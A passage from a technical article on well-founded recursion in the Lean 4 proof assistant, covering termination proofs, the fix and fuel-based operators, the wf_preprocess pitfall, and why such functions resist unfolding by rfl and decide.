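- `omega`, the procedure for linear arithmetic
- `array_get_dec`, `array_mem_dec` and `sizeOf_list_dec`, which prove that an element is smaller than the array or list it belongs to
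- two theorems about iterating through a string

For `div`, `omega` can prove `n - k < n` from the two failed tests. In Euclid's algorithm, the `have` puts `n % m < m` into the context, and `assumption` finds it there. The obligation for `Tree.map` needs the fact about list elements.

Users can add to the list. This declaration makes `decreasing_trivial` try `linarith` as well, a tactic for linear inequalities from Mathlib:

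```lean
macro_rules
  | `(tactic| decreasing_trivial) => `(tactic| linarith)
```

Someone who defines a new container type can use the same mechanism to add a theorem about the size of its elements, as the manual does for `Pair`.

### A true obligation that the default can't prove

The choice between `Prod.Lex.left` and `Prod.Lex.right` is final. If it leads to an unprovable goal, `decreasing_tactic` doesn't go back and try something else. The manual shows the consequence with a modified Ackermann function:

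```lean
def synack : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     y     => y + 1
  | x + 1, 0     => synack x 1
  | x + 1, y + 1 => synack x (synack (x / 2 + 1) y)
termination_by x y => (x, y)
```

The only change is in the inner call of the last line, which has `x / 2 + 1` where the original has `x + 1`. Its obligation is

(x / 2 + 1, y) ≺ (x + 1, y + 1)

and this is true. The first component never increases, and the second always decreases. But `x / 2 + 1` isn't definitionally equal to `x + 1`, so the tactic applies `Prod.Lex.left` and has to prove `x / 2 + 1 < x + 1`. For `x = 0` this is `1 < 1`.

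The library has a more general theorem, `Prod.Lex.right'`, for pairs whose first component is a natural number. It requires only that the first component doesn't increase and that the second decreases. With it we can write the proof by hand:

```lean
decreasing_by
  · apply Prod.Lex.left
    omega
  · apply Prod.Lex.right'
    · omega
    · omega
  · apply Prod.Lex.left
    omega
```

The first bullet deals with `synack x 1`, the second with the inner call, and the third with the outer call. The outer call's first component decreases from `x + 1` to `x`, so the result of the inner call doesn't matter there.

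Lean couldn't use `Prod.Lex.right'` everywhere. In the call `synack x 1`, the second argument increases from 0 to 1, so a proof that it decreases would fail. The tactic would have to try one theorem and fall back on the other, and its designers chose to avoid such backtracking.

Deleting the `termination_by` clause doesn't help either. The table accepts `≤` for the first component of the inner call, so Lean can select `(x, y)` and then fail to prove the obligation. The user gets an error showing the goal `x / 2 + 1 < x + 1`, even though the measure is valid. Isabelle's method avoids this problem because it stores the theorems behind the table entries and assembles the final proof from them, using a rule that allows `≤`. Lean's search passes on only the measure, in a form the user could have written, and Lean then has to prove the obligations from scratch.

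### Writing `decreasing_by`

The `decreasing_by` clause comes after `termination_by` and contains a tactic script. Lean runs the script once, with the obligations for all recursive calls as goals. Most tactics work on the first goal only, so `decreasing_by omega` is enough for `div`, which has one recursive call, but would leave a goal open in a function with two. The programmer can then write a bullet for each goal, as in `synack`, or use `all_goals`:

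```lean
def gcdSub (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a = 0 then b
  else if b = 0 then a
  else if b < a then gcdSub (a - b) b
  else gcdSub a (b - a)
termination_by a + b
decreasing_by all_goals omega
```

This version of the greatest common divisor is adapted from the Lean 4.6.0 announcement. Each recursive call subtracts a positive number from one argument, so the sum of the arguments decreases. The sum isn't a basic measure, but Lean can use the pair `(a, b)` instead.

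Before version 4.6.0, Lean ran the script separately on every goal, so a script from that time may fail today without `all_goals`. The old `termination_by` clause also repeated the function's name and parameters, as in `termination_by gcdSub a b => a + b`.

A `decreasing_by` clause rules out structural recursion, even for a function that would pass as structurally recursive. If there is no `termination_by` clause, Lean also uses the `decreasing_by` script in its search for a measure. To fill the table, it runs the script on one goal at a time, each a `<` or `≤` between two natural numbers. A script written for the final obligations can fail on these goals.

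For example, this is a correct proof for the original `ack` with the measure `(x, y)`:

```lean
decreasing_by
  · apply Prod.Lex.left    -- ack x 1
    omega
  · apply Prod.Lex.right   -- ack (x + 1) y
    omega
  · apply Prod.Lex.left    -- the outer call
    omega
```

Without `termination_by`, Lean reports that it could not find a decreasing measure:

```
             x1 x2
1) 632:16-23  ?  ?
2) 633:27-40  _  _
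3) 633:20-41  _  _
```

The script begins with a theorem about pairs, but the goals in the table contain no pairs. It therefore fails for both measures at the first call, and Lean cannot prove termination. Lean can handle `ack` with no clauses, so adding a correct proof causes the failure here. Adding `termination_by x y => (x, y)` fixes it, and the manual recommends always writing the measure along with an explicit proof.

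### McCarthy's 91 function

Some functions need more than a better tactic or a cleverer measure. A well-known example is McCarthy's 91 function:

```lean
def f91 (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if 100 < n then n - 10
  else f91 (f91 (n + 11))
```

`f91` returns 91 for every `n` up to 100 and `n - 10` for larger numbers. For example, `f91 99` first calls `f91 110`, which returns 100. It then calls `f91 100`, which calls `f91 111` to get 101 and then `f91 101` to get 91.

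Lean can't prove by itself that this function terminates, and *F91 in Lean* (Breitner, 2025) explains why a measure such as `101 - n` doesn't help. The inner call is easy, because `n + 11` is either closer to 101 than `n` is or beyond it. For the outer call, the obligation is `101 - r < 101 - n`, where `r` is the result of the inner call. Since `n` is at most 100, this means `r` must be greater than `n`.

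That is true, because `r` is 91 if `n` is below 90 and `n + 1` if `n` is between 90 and 100. But as with `nest` in the previous section, the termination proof can't use what we know about the function's results.

The same remedy works too, which is to return a proof along with the result. A rather weak bound is enough:

```lean
def f91Sub (n : Nat) : { r : Nat // n < r + 11 } :=
  if h : n > 100 then ⟨n - 10, by omega⟩
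  else
    let ⟨r, hr⟩ := f91Sub (n + 11)
    let ⟨s, hs⟩ := f91Sub r
    ⟨s, by omega⟩
termination_by 101 - n
```

Each value of the return type is a number `r` paired with a proof that `n < r + 11`. For the inner call, the inequality is `n + 11 < r + 11`, so `n < r`, which is what the obligation for the outer call requires. The outer call returns a number `s` with `r < s + 11`. Together with `n < r`, this gives `n < s + 11`, the bound required for the final result. Breitner mentions this approach but warns that it can be hard or tedious for larger examples. The programmer has to find a property that is strong enough for the termination proof and can also be proved within the function's own definition.

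Breitner's own solution avoids the termination proof with `partial_fixpoint`, which arrived with Lean 4.17.0 in March 2025, and has the function return an `Option`. In a slightly different notation from Breitner's, the definition is:

```lean
def f91Opt (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if n > 100 then some (n - 10)
  else do
    let r ← f91Opt (n + 11)
    f91Opt r
partial_fixpoint
```

In the logic, the value is `none` for any input on which the function doesn't terminate. Lean accepts the definition, and the compiled program returns `some 91` for 42. We haven't yet proved that `none` never occurs, but the function now exists, so we can prove theorems about it in any order.

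Breitner first proves that the result is `some (n - 10)` if `n` is above 100, which follows directly from the definition. The main theorem is that the result is `some 91` for every `n` up to 100, and its proof is recursive:

- If `n` is below 90, the theorem for `n + 11` shows that the inner call returns 91, and the theorem for 91 gives the result of the outer call.
- If `n` is between 90 and 99, the inner call returns `n + 1`, and the theorem for `n + 1` finishes the proof.
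- If `n` is 100, the inner call returns 101, and the definition gives 91.

This proof also has termination obligations. Each recursive use applies the theorem to a larger number that is still at most 100, so `100 - n` decreases. Lean can get this measure from the theorem's hypothesis `n ≤ 100`, so Breitner needed no `termination_by` clause. The obligations are now plain arithmetic, because the proof replaces the inner call with a known number before it reaches the outer one.

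The two theorems imply that `f91Opt` always returns a value. Breitner uses that fact to define a last version, `f91!`, which extracts the number from the `Option` and so has the originally intended type, `Nat → Nat`.

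## What does Lean build from the termination proof, and what does the program run?

Lean produces two versions of a function such as `div`. For the logic, the elaborator builds a non-recursive term that contains the termination proof, and the kernel checks it. For execution, the compiler translates the pre-definition, which still calls itself and contains no proof. The two versions normally agree, but users can add a rule that makes them differ. Lean then accepts a function that has a value for every input in the logic but never returns when it runs.

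### Accessible values

So far, a well-founded relation has been one with no infinite descending chain. Lean's own definition starts from the bottom instead. Here it is with simplified types:

```lean
inductive Acc {α : Type} (r : α → α → Prop) : α → Prop where
  | intro (x : α) (below : ∀ y, r y x → Acc r y) : Acc r x

inductive WellFounded {α : Type} (r : α → α → Prop) : Prop where
  | intro (all : ∀ x, Acc r x) : WellFounded r
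```

`r y x` can be read as "y is smaller than x" and `Acc r x` as "x is accessible". The only way to prove that x is accessible is to prove that everything smaller than x is accessible. No natural number is smaller than 0, so 0 is accessible. Then 1 is accessible because 0 is, 2 because 0 and 1 are, and so on. A relation is well-founded if every value is accessible. Under the usual `<`, no integer is accessible. A proof for 0 would have to contain a proof for −1, which would have to contain one for −2, and so on, but a term of an inductive type can't contain an infinite chain of nested proofs.

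A proof that 7 is accessible therefore contains a proof that 5 is accessible as a strict sub-part. This makes the call from `div 7 2` to `div 5 2` structural in the accessibility proof, though not in the number, and lets a logic that has only recursors support well-founded recursion. The Lean Language Reference describes the technique as a translation into recursion over accessibility proofs.

A programmer can also choose the relation. The function `wrap` in Lean's *Init.WF*, the library file with these definitions, attaches to a value the proof that it is accessible. With `termination_by otherWF.wrap n`, Lean uses the relation from `otherWF` instead of less-than. For example, a function that counts up to 100 could use the relation in which y is "smaller" than x if x < y ≤ 100.

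### The operator `WellFounded.fix`

The elaborator builds the function with an operator called `WellFounded.fix`. Its type looks forbidding, even in this simplified form for a function from a type `A` to a type `B`:

```lean
WellFounded.fix : WellFounded r →
  (F : (x : A) → ((y : A) → r y x → B) → B) →
  A → B
```

For `div`, both `A` and `B` are `Nat`. The first argument to `fix` is a proof that the relation `r` is well-founded. The second, `F`, is a single step of the function we want. It takes an input `x` and a stand-in for the function itself, and returns the result for `x`. The stand-in's type requires `F` to supply a proof that `y` is smaller than `x` whenever it applies the stand-in to `y`. From these two arguments, `fix` produces a result for every `x`.

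A theorem called `WellFounded.fix_eq` describes what comes out. If we abbreviate `hwf.fix F` to `fix F`, it states

fix F x = F x (fun y _ => fix F y).

In words, the finished function's value at x is the result of applying `F` once at x, with the finished function itself as the stand-in. The underscore marks the proof that y is smaller than x, which the stand-in takes as an argument but does not use.

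### Building division

`WellFounded.fix` produces a function of one argument, so Lean packs all the parameters that vary between calls into a single value. `div` needs no packing, because `k` stays the same and only `n` varies. In the Ackermann function both parameters vary, so Lean combines them into a pair ⟨x, y⟩. The angle brackets in the unsimplified obligation for Euclid's algorithm came from this step. If `f` and `g` are mutually recursive, Lean also combines them into one function whose argument carries a label for `f` or for `g`, and the body checks the label first.

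Next, Lean uses `invImage` to turn the programmer's measure into a relation on the packed values, in which y is smaller than x if the measure of y is smaller than the measure of x. For `div` the measure is `n`, so the relation is ordinary less-than. In `search`, which tries the numbers from `start` to `stop`, only `start` varies, and the measure is `stop - start`. With `stop = 3`, the value 1 is therefore smaller than 0 in this relation, because 3 − 1 is less than 3 − 0. The measure's relation is well-founded, so the new one is too, since an infinite descending chain of parameters would give an infinite descending chain of measures.

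The last step is to replace each recursive call with a call to the stand-in and to put the termination proof next to the argument. Here is the result for `div`, adapted from the manual's handwritten version:

```lean
noncomputable def divFix (n k : Nat) : Nat :=
  Nat.lt_wfRel.wf.fix
    (fun m self =>
      if h₁ : k = 0 then 0
      else if h₂ : m < k then 0
      else 1 + self (m - k) (by show m - k < m; omega))
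    n
```

The term `Nat.lt_wfRel.wf` is the library's proof that less-than is well-founded on the natural numbers. The function after it is `F`, where `m` is the current number and `self` is the stand-in. Where the original has `div (n - k) k`, this version has `self (m - k)` followed by a proof of `m - k < m`, which is the termination obligation. If we delete the test for a zero divisor, we can't supply that proof, so there is no term to give to the kernel.

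The original equation follows from `fix_eq`:

```
divFix n k
  = F n (fun y _ => divFix y k)
  = if k = 0 then 0
    else if n < k then 0
    else 1 + divFix (n - k) k
```

The first line applies the theorem and the second fills in `F`. The termination proof disappears in the second line because the stand-in doesn't use it. The final equation is therefore the one the programmer wrote and contains neither the proof nor `fix`. Lean derives such an equation for every function it builds this way, and people use the one for `div` to prove things about it without looking at the underlying term.

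### Where the values come from

Lean's library has changed how `fix` works. In the older version, `fix` recursed on the accessibility proof. To compute the result for 7, it took the proof that 7 is accessible, and for the call on 5 it used the proof for 5 contained in the proof for 7. Lean's logic generally doesn't allow extracting data such as numbers from a proof, but it makes an exception for `Acc`.

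The current version avoids the exception. It defines a relation called `FixGraph` between inputs and results. For division by 2, the relation contains the pairs (1, 0), (3, 1), (5, 2) and (7, 3), among others. The only rule for adding pairs is that if a table `g` gives every y smaller than x a result that the relation pairs with y, then the relation also pairs x with `F x g`. To get the pair (7, 3), we take the table of correct results for 0 to 6, and `F` looks up the result for 5, which is 2, and adds 1. Two theorems establish that every accessible input has a result and that no input has more than one. `Classical.choice`, one of the three axioms that Lean supplies, picks the result, so `fix` no longer needs to inspect a proof.

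This prepares for a change to the logic. Lean's documentation mentions a plan to restrict the recursor of `Acc` to propositions, "so that the kernel never has to reduce a proof". In an August 2025 discussion thread, *Definitional well-founded recursion* (Shastri, 2025), Parth Shastri had asked why Lean didn't simply remove the exception for `Acc`. Mario Carneiro replied that this would require huge changes to existing code. Joachim Breitner doubted that, since he assumed that users in practice no longer relied on `fix` computing anything, and suggested making `fix_eq` an axiom. The new definition doesn't need an extra axiom, because `fix_eq` is still a theorem.

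### Fuel for number-valued measures

Since January 2026, Lean has used an operator other than `WellFounded.fix` for functions whose measure is a natural number, such as `div`, `fib` and `search`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.27.0* (2026) lists this as change 7965. Lean still uses `WellFounded.fix` for measures such as the pair for the Ackermann function, and the manual's account of the construction covers only that operator.

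The new operator, `WellFounded.Nat.fix`, takes the same kind of step function `F`, but it recurses on fuel and not on an accessibility proof. For division it amounts to this:

```lean
def divFuel (k : Nat) : (fuel n : Nat) → n < fuel → Nat
  | 0,        _, hn => absurd hn (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
  | fuel + 1, n, hn =>
    if h₁ : k = 0 then 0
    else if h₂ : n < k then 0
    else 1 + divFuel k fuel (n - k) (by omega)

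def divNat (n k : Nat) : Nat :=
  divFuel k (n + 1) n (by omega)
```

`divFuel` is structurally recursive, because each call matches on the fuel and passes one unit less to the next call. Callers don't have to guess how much fuel is enough, because the operator starts with one more than the measure. The function needs no result for when the fuel runs out, because it also takes a proof that the measure is less than the fuel, and no such proof exists when the fuel is 0.

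The termination proof keeps this condition true, because n < fuel + 1 and n − k < n together imply n − k < fuel. For 7 divided by 2, the number goes through 7, 5, 3 and 1 while the fuel goes through 8, 7, 6 and 5.

After one step the fuel for 5 is 7, whereas a fresh call to `divNat 5 2` would start with 6. The two calls give the same result, but this has to be proved. The library theorem `go_congr` shows that any two amounts of fuel above the measure lead to the same value, and the general equation for `WellFounded.Nat.fix` depends on it. This is one reason the equation for `div` is a theorem and doesn't hold by computation alone.

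It may seem wasteful to start with so much fuel. To divide 1,000,000 by 500,000 we need two recursive calls, and the operator begins with 1,000,001 units. But unused fuel costs almost nothing. In *Well-founded recursion on Nat* (Velleman, 2026), Robin Arnez explains this with the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, and a deliberately absurd amount of fuel. The function is

log2 n = if n < 2 then 0 else log2 (n / 2) + 1.

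Write R f n for the recursor applied to fuel f and input n. For the input 3 and a billion units of fuel, the kernel proceeds like this:

```
R 1000000000 3
  = if 3 < 2 then 0 else R 999999999 (3 / 2) + 1
  = R 999999999 (3 / 2) + 1
  = (if 3 / 2 < 2 then 0
     else R 999999998 (3 / 2 / 2) + 1) + 1
  = 0 + 1
  = 1
```

The kernel expands the recursor one step at a time. After the first step the rest of the recursion is in the `else` branch, and the kernel touches it only because 3 < 2 is false. After the second step, 3 / 2 is 1, so the condition is true, and the kernel drops the `else` branch with its 999,999,998 units of fuel. It has expanded the recursor twice, once for each call the function really makes. The fuel limits how deep the recursion may go, but it doesn't determine how deep it goes. (The real operator would start with 4 units for the input 3.)

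Arnez also had Lean compute the greatest common divisor of the 5000th and 5001st Fibonacci numbers. The fuel was a 1,046-digit number, as Junyan Xu pointed out in the same thread, so no computer could count it down. Euclid's algorithm needs about 5,000 steps for these inputs, and Lean took about a second.

All this requires the fuel to be a known number. If `n` is a variable, a small device in the definition stops the kernel from expanding the recursion. The next section describes how this affects `rfl` and `decide`.

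### The running program

`#eval div 7 2` runs code that the compiler generated from the pre-definition, not from these terms. The program compares, subtracts, calls itself and adds 1. It contains no fuel, accessibility proof or proof that `n - k` is smaller than `n`, so well-founded recursion doesn't slow it down, however large the termination proof is.

The separation puzzled Joe Hendrix when he tried to do the elaborator's work by hand. In *Computable WellFounded.fix* (Hendrix, 2025) he noted that the elaborator uses `WellFounded.fix` even though the compiler couldn't generate code for it. This is also why `divFix` has the word `noncomputable` in front of it. Hendrix wrote a version that the compiler could handle, which simply repeats the equation from `fix_eq` as a recursive definition:

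```lean
def wfFix {A B : Type} [WellFoundedRelation A]
    (F : (x : A) →
      ((y : A) → WellFoundedRelation.rel y x → B) → B)
    (x : A) : B :=
  F x (fun y _ => wfFix F y)
termination_by x
```

This is a simplified form of his definition. In the logic, Lean builds `wfFix` from `WellFounded.fix` as before, but the compiler treats it as an ordinary recursive function. Since Lean 4.27.0, the standard library has used the same technique, as Lean's *Init.WFComputable* documents. The library defines a recursive `fixC` and gives the compiler a theorem that lets it replace `fix` with `fixC`, so handwritten definitions such as `divFix` can now run as well.

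The term `div` and the program `div` are separate objects, but a proof gives us part of the reason to expect a theorem about one to hold for the other. The kernel has checked that the term satisfies the equation the programmer wrote, and the program computes by following that equation from left to right. Every step of a run is thus an instance of a theorem, and if running `div 7 2` returns 3, then `div 7 2 = 3` is true in the logic. For the rest we rely on the compiler to translate the pre-definition correctly, because no theorem covers the machine code.

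We also want to know that the run ends at all. Here the termination proof helps, since it shows that the measure decreases at each recursive call. But each obligation comes with hypotheses, such as `¬n < k`, and the proof is only relevant to the program if those hypotheses are true whenever the program reaches the call. (Even then the program can fail for lack of memory. `div 1000000000 1` makes a billion nested calls, and the termination proof puts no useful limit on the stack.)

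### A function that never returns

Some of these hypotheses come from the `wf_preprocess` rules, including any that users add. Each rule is a proved equation, so the rewritten and original bodies are equal in the logic. But the compiler uses the original body, and equal expressions can behave differently when they run. The Lean Language Reference warns in particular about rules that remove part of an expression or change the order of evaluation by moving a term under a binder.

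The manual doesn't give an example. The following one is untested, but it follows the second pattern in the warning:

```lean
@[noinline]
def pick (c : Prop) [Decidable c] (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if c then a else b

@[wf_preprocess]
theorem pick_eq (c : Prop) [Decidable c] (a b : Nat) :
    pick c a b = if c then a else b := rfl

def down (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  pick (n = 0) 0 (down (n - 1))
termination_by n
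```

`pick` is an `if` written as an ordinary function, and the theorem `pick_eq` is true by definition. Without the `wf_preprocess` attribute, Lean would have to prove `n - 1 < n` with no hypotheses. This is false when `n` is 0, so Lean would reject `down`.

With the attribute, preprocessing should turn `pick` into an `if`, and Lean's own rule then turns that into a dependent `if`. The recursive call is now in the `else` branch, where the hypothesis `¬n = 0` implies `n - 1 < n`. Lean should accept the function without `sorry` or any new axiom. In the logic, `down n` is 0 for every `n`, which we could prove by induction.

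The compiled program, however, calls `pick`, and Lean evaluates a function's arguments before it calls the function. To compute `down 0`, it must first compute `down (0 - 1)`, which is `down 0` again, so the program calls itself until it runs out of stack. Without the `noinline` attribute, the compiler might copy the body of `pick` into `down` and move the recursive call into the `else` branch, which would prevent the infinite recursion.

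A rule that removes part of an expression could have a similar effect. Suppose someone adds the attribute to the theorem that x − x is 0, then defines a function `grow` whose value at `n` is `grow (n + 1) - grow (n + 1)`. After preprocessing, the body is 0 and contains no recursive calls, so there is nothing to prove, but the program still has to compute `grow (n + 1)`.

Neither example makes the logic inconsistent. The equation `down n = pick (n = 0) 0 (down (n - 1))` has a solution, the function that is always 0, whereas the equation for division by zero had none. So theorems about `down` are still true of the logical function. But the compiled program may not halt, even though Lean accepts the definition without a `sorry`. The built-in rules for `if` and `List.map` don't create this problem, because a compiled `if` runs only the branch it selects and `List.map` applies its function only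 to elements of the list.

### Termination proofs from outside

The Isabelle-like construction that Breitner worked out in March 2025 would make this rewriting unnecessary, because it leaves the function's body alone. For division, his step function would be

```lean
fun f n =>
  if k = 0 then 0
  else if n < k then 0
  else 1 + f (n - k)
```

where `f` takes just a number. Termination becomes a separate condition on this function, that it calls `f` only on numbers smaller than `n`. Stating this in Lean takes some ingenuity, because the logic has no direct way to ask which calls a function makes. Breitner's condition requires the existence of a second step function whose stand-in does demand proofs, and which gives the same results as the first. For division, the function inside `divFix` would serve. His operator uses the second function internally, but its defining equation mentions only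 the first, which matches what the programmer wrote.

The idea for the alternative construction came from `partial_fixpoint`, which already works with an unmodified body and a separate condition. The obstacle was functional induction. Lean generates the induction principle by altering the step function to return a proof instead of a number, and that proof needs facts such as `¬n < k`, or that a subtree belongs to the list of subtrees. Under the alternative construction, the facts that preprocessing adds would exist only in the termination proof, so the altered step function couldn't use them. Breitner thought he would very likely have switched Lean to the new construction if functional induction hadn't already existed.

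Lean's ordinary recursive definitions still use the old approach, but the standard library has since added `WellFounded.extrinsicFix`, which arrived in Lean 4.27.0. Breitner's construction separates the termination proof from the function body but still requires the proof at the time of definition. With `extrinsicFix`, the programmer can define and run the function first, and needs a termination proof only to verify its behavior. In the logic, such an operator can be defined by cases. If the relation is well-founded, the value comes from `WellFounded.fix`, and otherwise it can be any value of the result type. The defining equation becomes available once someone proves that the relation is well-founded.

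The library uses the operator for iterators, which produce values one at a time. Collecting all the values with `it.toList` used to require a proof that the iterator `it` is finite. That proof is no longer required, so the program runs forever if `it` is infinite. Programmers who want the old guarantee can write `it.ensureTermination.toList`. A later release added `WellFounded.partialExtrinsicFix`, which the Lean Language Reference lists as a tool for implementing and verifying functions that terminate only partially.

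## Why does such a function not unfold by computation?

A newcomer to Lean, Ruotong (2025), in *Why is this evaluation not provable with rfl?*, asked why Lean rejects the last line of this code (`walk` had another name in the question):

```lean
def walk {α : Type} : α × List α → List (α × List α)
  | (a, [])      => [(a, [])]
  | (a, b :: bs) => (a, bs) :: walk (b, bs)

example : walk (0, []) = [(0, [])] := rfl
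```

The equation is the function's first clause with 0 for `a` and involves no recursive call, but Lean still reports a type mismatch. Lean accepts the equation if we remove the recursive call from the other clause, or if we write `by rw [walk]`, which applies the clause as a theorem.

Chris Bailey replied that the pair causes the trouble. The recursive call is on `(b, bs)`, which is a new pair and not a part of the old one. Structural recursion therefore fails, and Lean switches to well-founded recursion without a message. With two separate arguments, `bs` is a part of the second argument, and `rfl` works:

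```lean
def walk' {α : Type} : α → List α → List (α × List α)
  | a, []      => [(a, [])]
  | a, b :: bs => (a, bs) :: walk' b bs

example : walk' 0 [] = [(0, [])] := rfl
```

Neither version has a `termination_by` clause, so the source code doesn't show the difference, but the `#print` command does. Aniva (2025), in *How can `WellFounded.fix` be noncomputable?*, posted the `#print` output for a function that halves its argument. The output starts with `@[irreducible]` and contains `fix`, the operator from the previous section.

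### Computing with a proof

The older version of `fix` recursed on an accessibility proof, which made the kernel do a lot of work. A recursor can reduce only when the term it recurses on is a constructor application, so the kernel had to unfold the proof until it had the form `Acc.intro x below`, then do the same with a smaller proof from `below` for the next recursive call.

People rarely write proofs with unfolding in mind. Proofs are long chains of theorems applied to other theorems, and Breitner warned that unfolding them can take exponential time. The kernel does this work even though the result doesn't depend on the details of the proof.

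The kernel can also get stuck. Users usually notice this when they use `decide`, a tactic that proves a statement by evaluating a decision procedure for it. The procedure returns `isTrue` with a proof or `isFalse` with a refutation, and `decide` works only if the evaluation reaches one of these results.

Hernández (2025), in *Reducibility and decreasing_by*, wrote a decision procedure for a trivially true statement about two numbers m and n. The procedure counted m down to 0 and used the pair (m, n) as its measure. `decide` proved the statement for m = 2 and n = 2 when the procedure had a real termination proof, but failed when `sorry` replaced that proof. Hernández had expected Lean to erase the proof in both cases. Breitner replied that only the compiler erases proofs. The kernel has to reduce the termination proof and can get stuck on the axiom behind `sorry`.

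When Hernández removed n and used m alone as the measure, `decide` worked even with `sorry`. Nobody in the thread explained this, but the likely reason is how the library proves that the orders on pairs and on single numbers are well-founded. To show that a smaller pair is accessible, the library's proof distinguishes whether the first or the second component decreased, and the kernel can determine that only from the termination proof. For single numbers, the library's proof can compare the numbers themselves.

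Three obstacles can now keep such a function from unfolding by computation, though not all of them apply to every function. They date from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

### The irreducible mark

A mark on each definition determines whether Lean's tactics unfold it. The Lean 4.9.0 announcement describes three levels. Lean unfolds reducible definitions almost everywhere. It unfolds semireducible ones, the default for `def`, in ordinary checks such as `rfl` but not in potentially slow automation such as `simp`. It leaves irreducible ones folded unless the user explicitly asks to unfold them.

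Since version 4.9.0, Lean has marked functions that use well-founded recursion as irreducible by default. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.9.0* (2024) lists this as change 4061 and explains that unfolding these functions takes a lot of computation and often doesn't help. The release also added the `unseal` command, which makes a definition semireducible for the rest of a section or for a single theorem. To repair an old `rfl` proof, users could write `unseal f in` above the theorem, mark the function `@[semireducible]`, or replace `rfl` with rewriting.

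The mark affects the elaborator and the tactics but not the kernel. In Ruotong's question, for example, the command `#reduce`, which evaluates a term as far as possible, printed `[(0, [])]` for `walk (0, [])` even though `rfl` failed. Ruotong's project used an older version of Lean, in which the mark was the only obstacle.

Ten days after the release of 4.9.0, Limperg (2024), in *Should wfrec defs require an @[irreducible] annotation?*, reported that users kept asking about the change. Limperg's examples used a function that returns its argument. With another name and in pattern-matching style, it looks like this:

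```lean
def copy : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | k + 1 => copy k + 1
termination_by k => k
```

The proof `by rfl` worked for `copy 0 = 0`, but `by exact rfl` didn't. Lean also rejected a proof of `P 5` where the goal was `P (copy 5)`. Breitner considered it a bug that `by rfl` worked, because the tactic ignored the mark in some cases.

Limperg suggested that Lean should require an explicit annotation on every such function, so that the error message for a missing one could explain the situation. Breitner thought this would burden people who are happy to prove things by rewriting and don't need to know about the annotation. Lean still applies its default without requiring one.

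### Opaque proofs

Lean 4.19.0, from May 2025, also stopped the kernel from unfolding these functions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.19.0* (2025) describes change 5182, which makes the well-foundedness proof opaque. The kernel can't unfold an opaque proof, so it never reaches the constructor `Acc.intro`, and evaluation stops. According to the release notes, reducing these proofs tended to be prohibitively slow and regularly caused hard-to-debug kernel errors.

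The command `unseal` no longer helped, because it changes only the reducibility mark. Users could still avoid the opaque proof by writing `@[semireducible]` on the definition, but a later release removed that option, and Lean then warned that the annotation "is not effective".

The change broke proofs about sorting. Figueroa-Reid (2025), in *opaque recursion definitions break mergeSort decidability*, had used `decide` on sorted finite sets and reduced the failure to one line about merge sort:

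```lean
example : ([1] : List Nat).mergeSort (· ≤ ·) = [1] := by
  decide +kernel
```

The option `+kernel` gets around the irreducible mark by making the kernel do the evaluation. In Lean 4.19 this wasn't enough, even though the definition of `mergeSort` hadn't changed. Lean reported that the procedure for comparing two lists had got stuck evaluating `[1].mergeSort`.

The proof worked again with `unfold List.mergeSort` on the line before `decide +kernel`. This tactic rewrites with the function's equation and doesn't need the opaque proof. One step is enough for a one-element list because it removes `mergeSort` from the goal, but a longer list would still leave recursive calls on the two halves.

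### Fuel that isn't a known number

Lean 4.27.0 made many of these functions computable again in January 2026 by replacing the accessibility proof with fuel when the measure is a natural number. The Lean Language Reference mentions `decide` proofs as a use for this. Lean also accepts `@[semireducible]` on such functions without a warning again.

But some proofs that had worked in 4.19 still failed. Velleman had a version of Euclid's algorithm that can be written like this:

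```lean
@[semireducible]
def mygcd : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | a, 0     => a
  | a, n + 1 => mygcd (n + 1) (a % (n + 1))
termination_by _ b => b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt _ (Nat.succ_pos _)
```

Velleman asked why `rfl` no longer proved the function's second equation. Robin Arnez answered by comparing it with a statement about two specific numbers, for which the change went the other way:

| Statement, with proof `by rfl` | Lean 4.19 | Lean 4.27 |
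|---|---|---|
| `mygcd a (n + 1) = mygcd (n + 1) (a % (n + 1))` | works | fails |
| `mygcd 6765 10946 = 1` | fails | works |

The old construction could handle the equation with variables because that equation needs only one unfolding, which Breitner described as free for technical reasons. The numbers 6765 and 10946 are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, the worst case for Euclid's algorithm. The algorithm makes 20 recursive calls on them, and the old construction had to unfold proofs along the way.

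With fuel, the kernel can compute `mygcd 6765 10946`. In the equation with variables, the two sides have different amounts of fuel, as in the division example of the previous section. After one step, the left side has n + 1 units left, while the right side starts with `a % (n + 1) + 1`. The kernel can't verify by computation alone that this difference doesn't affect the result.

For a function whose measure falls by exactly one, the two amounts would agree, and the equation could hold by `rfl`. Lean's developers didn't want users to rely on such coincidences. The commit that introduced the change, *dedicated fix operator for well-founded recursion on Nat*, prevents them with a small function around the initial fuel:

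```lean
def Nat.eager (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if Nat.beq n n = true then n else n
```

The kernel has to evaluate the test before it can choose a branch, even though the test only compares `n` with itself and both branches return `n`. If `n` is 8, the test evaluates to `true` and the recursion can start, but if `n` is a variable, the kernel can't evaluate the test and never reaches the recursion.

The statement `div n 0 = 0` doesn't hold by computation for a variable `n`, even though the first line of `div` returns 0 whenever the divisor is 0. The kernel must evaluate the fuel before it reaches that line, and the fuel depends on `n`. For `div 7 0` the fuel is 8, so `div 7 0 = 0` does hold by computation.

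The irreducible mark still applies when the numbers are known. The developers tried making these functions semireducible by default, but the commit reports that this slowed Lean down. Proving `div 7 2 = 3` by `rfl` therefore requires marking `div` as `@[semireducible]`. Without that attribute, `decide +kernel` should work, since the kernel ignores the irreducible mark. The same should hold for `walk`, because Lean measures the pair by its size, which is a number, and for `mergeSort` if its measure is the length of the list.

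The change didn't help functions whose measure isn't a natural number, such as `ack`, which uses a pair. Such a function still has an opaque proof, and Lean still warns that `@[semireducible]` has no effect on it. Some programmers want to prevent unfolding, and they can do so by writing `termination_by (n, 0)` instead of `termination_by n`, which makes the measure a pair and so turns off the fuel. Lean's own library does this in a function on logic circuits, with a comment that the circuits contain large concrete numbers and that Lean shouldn't try to evaluate them.

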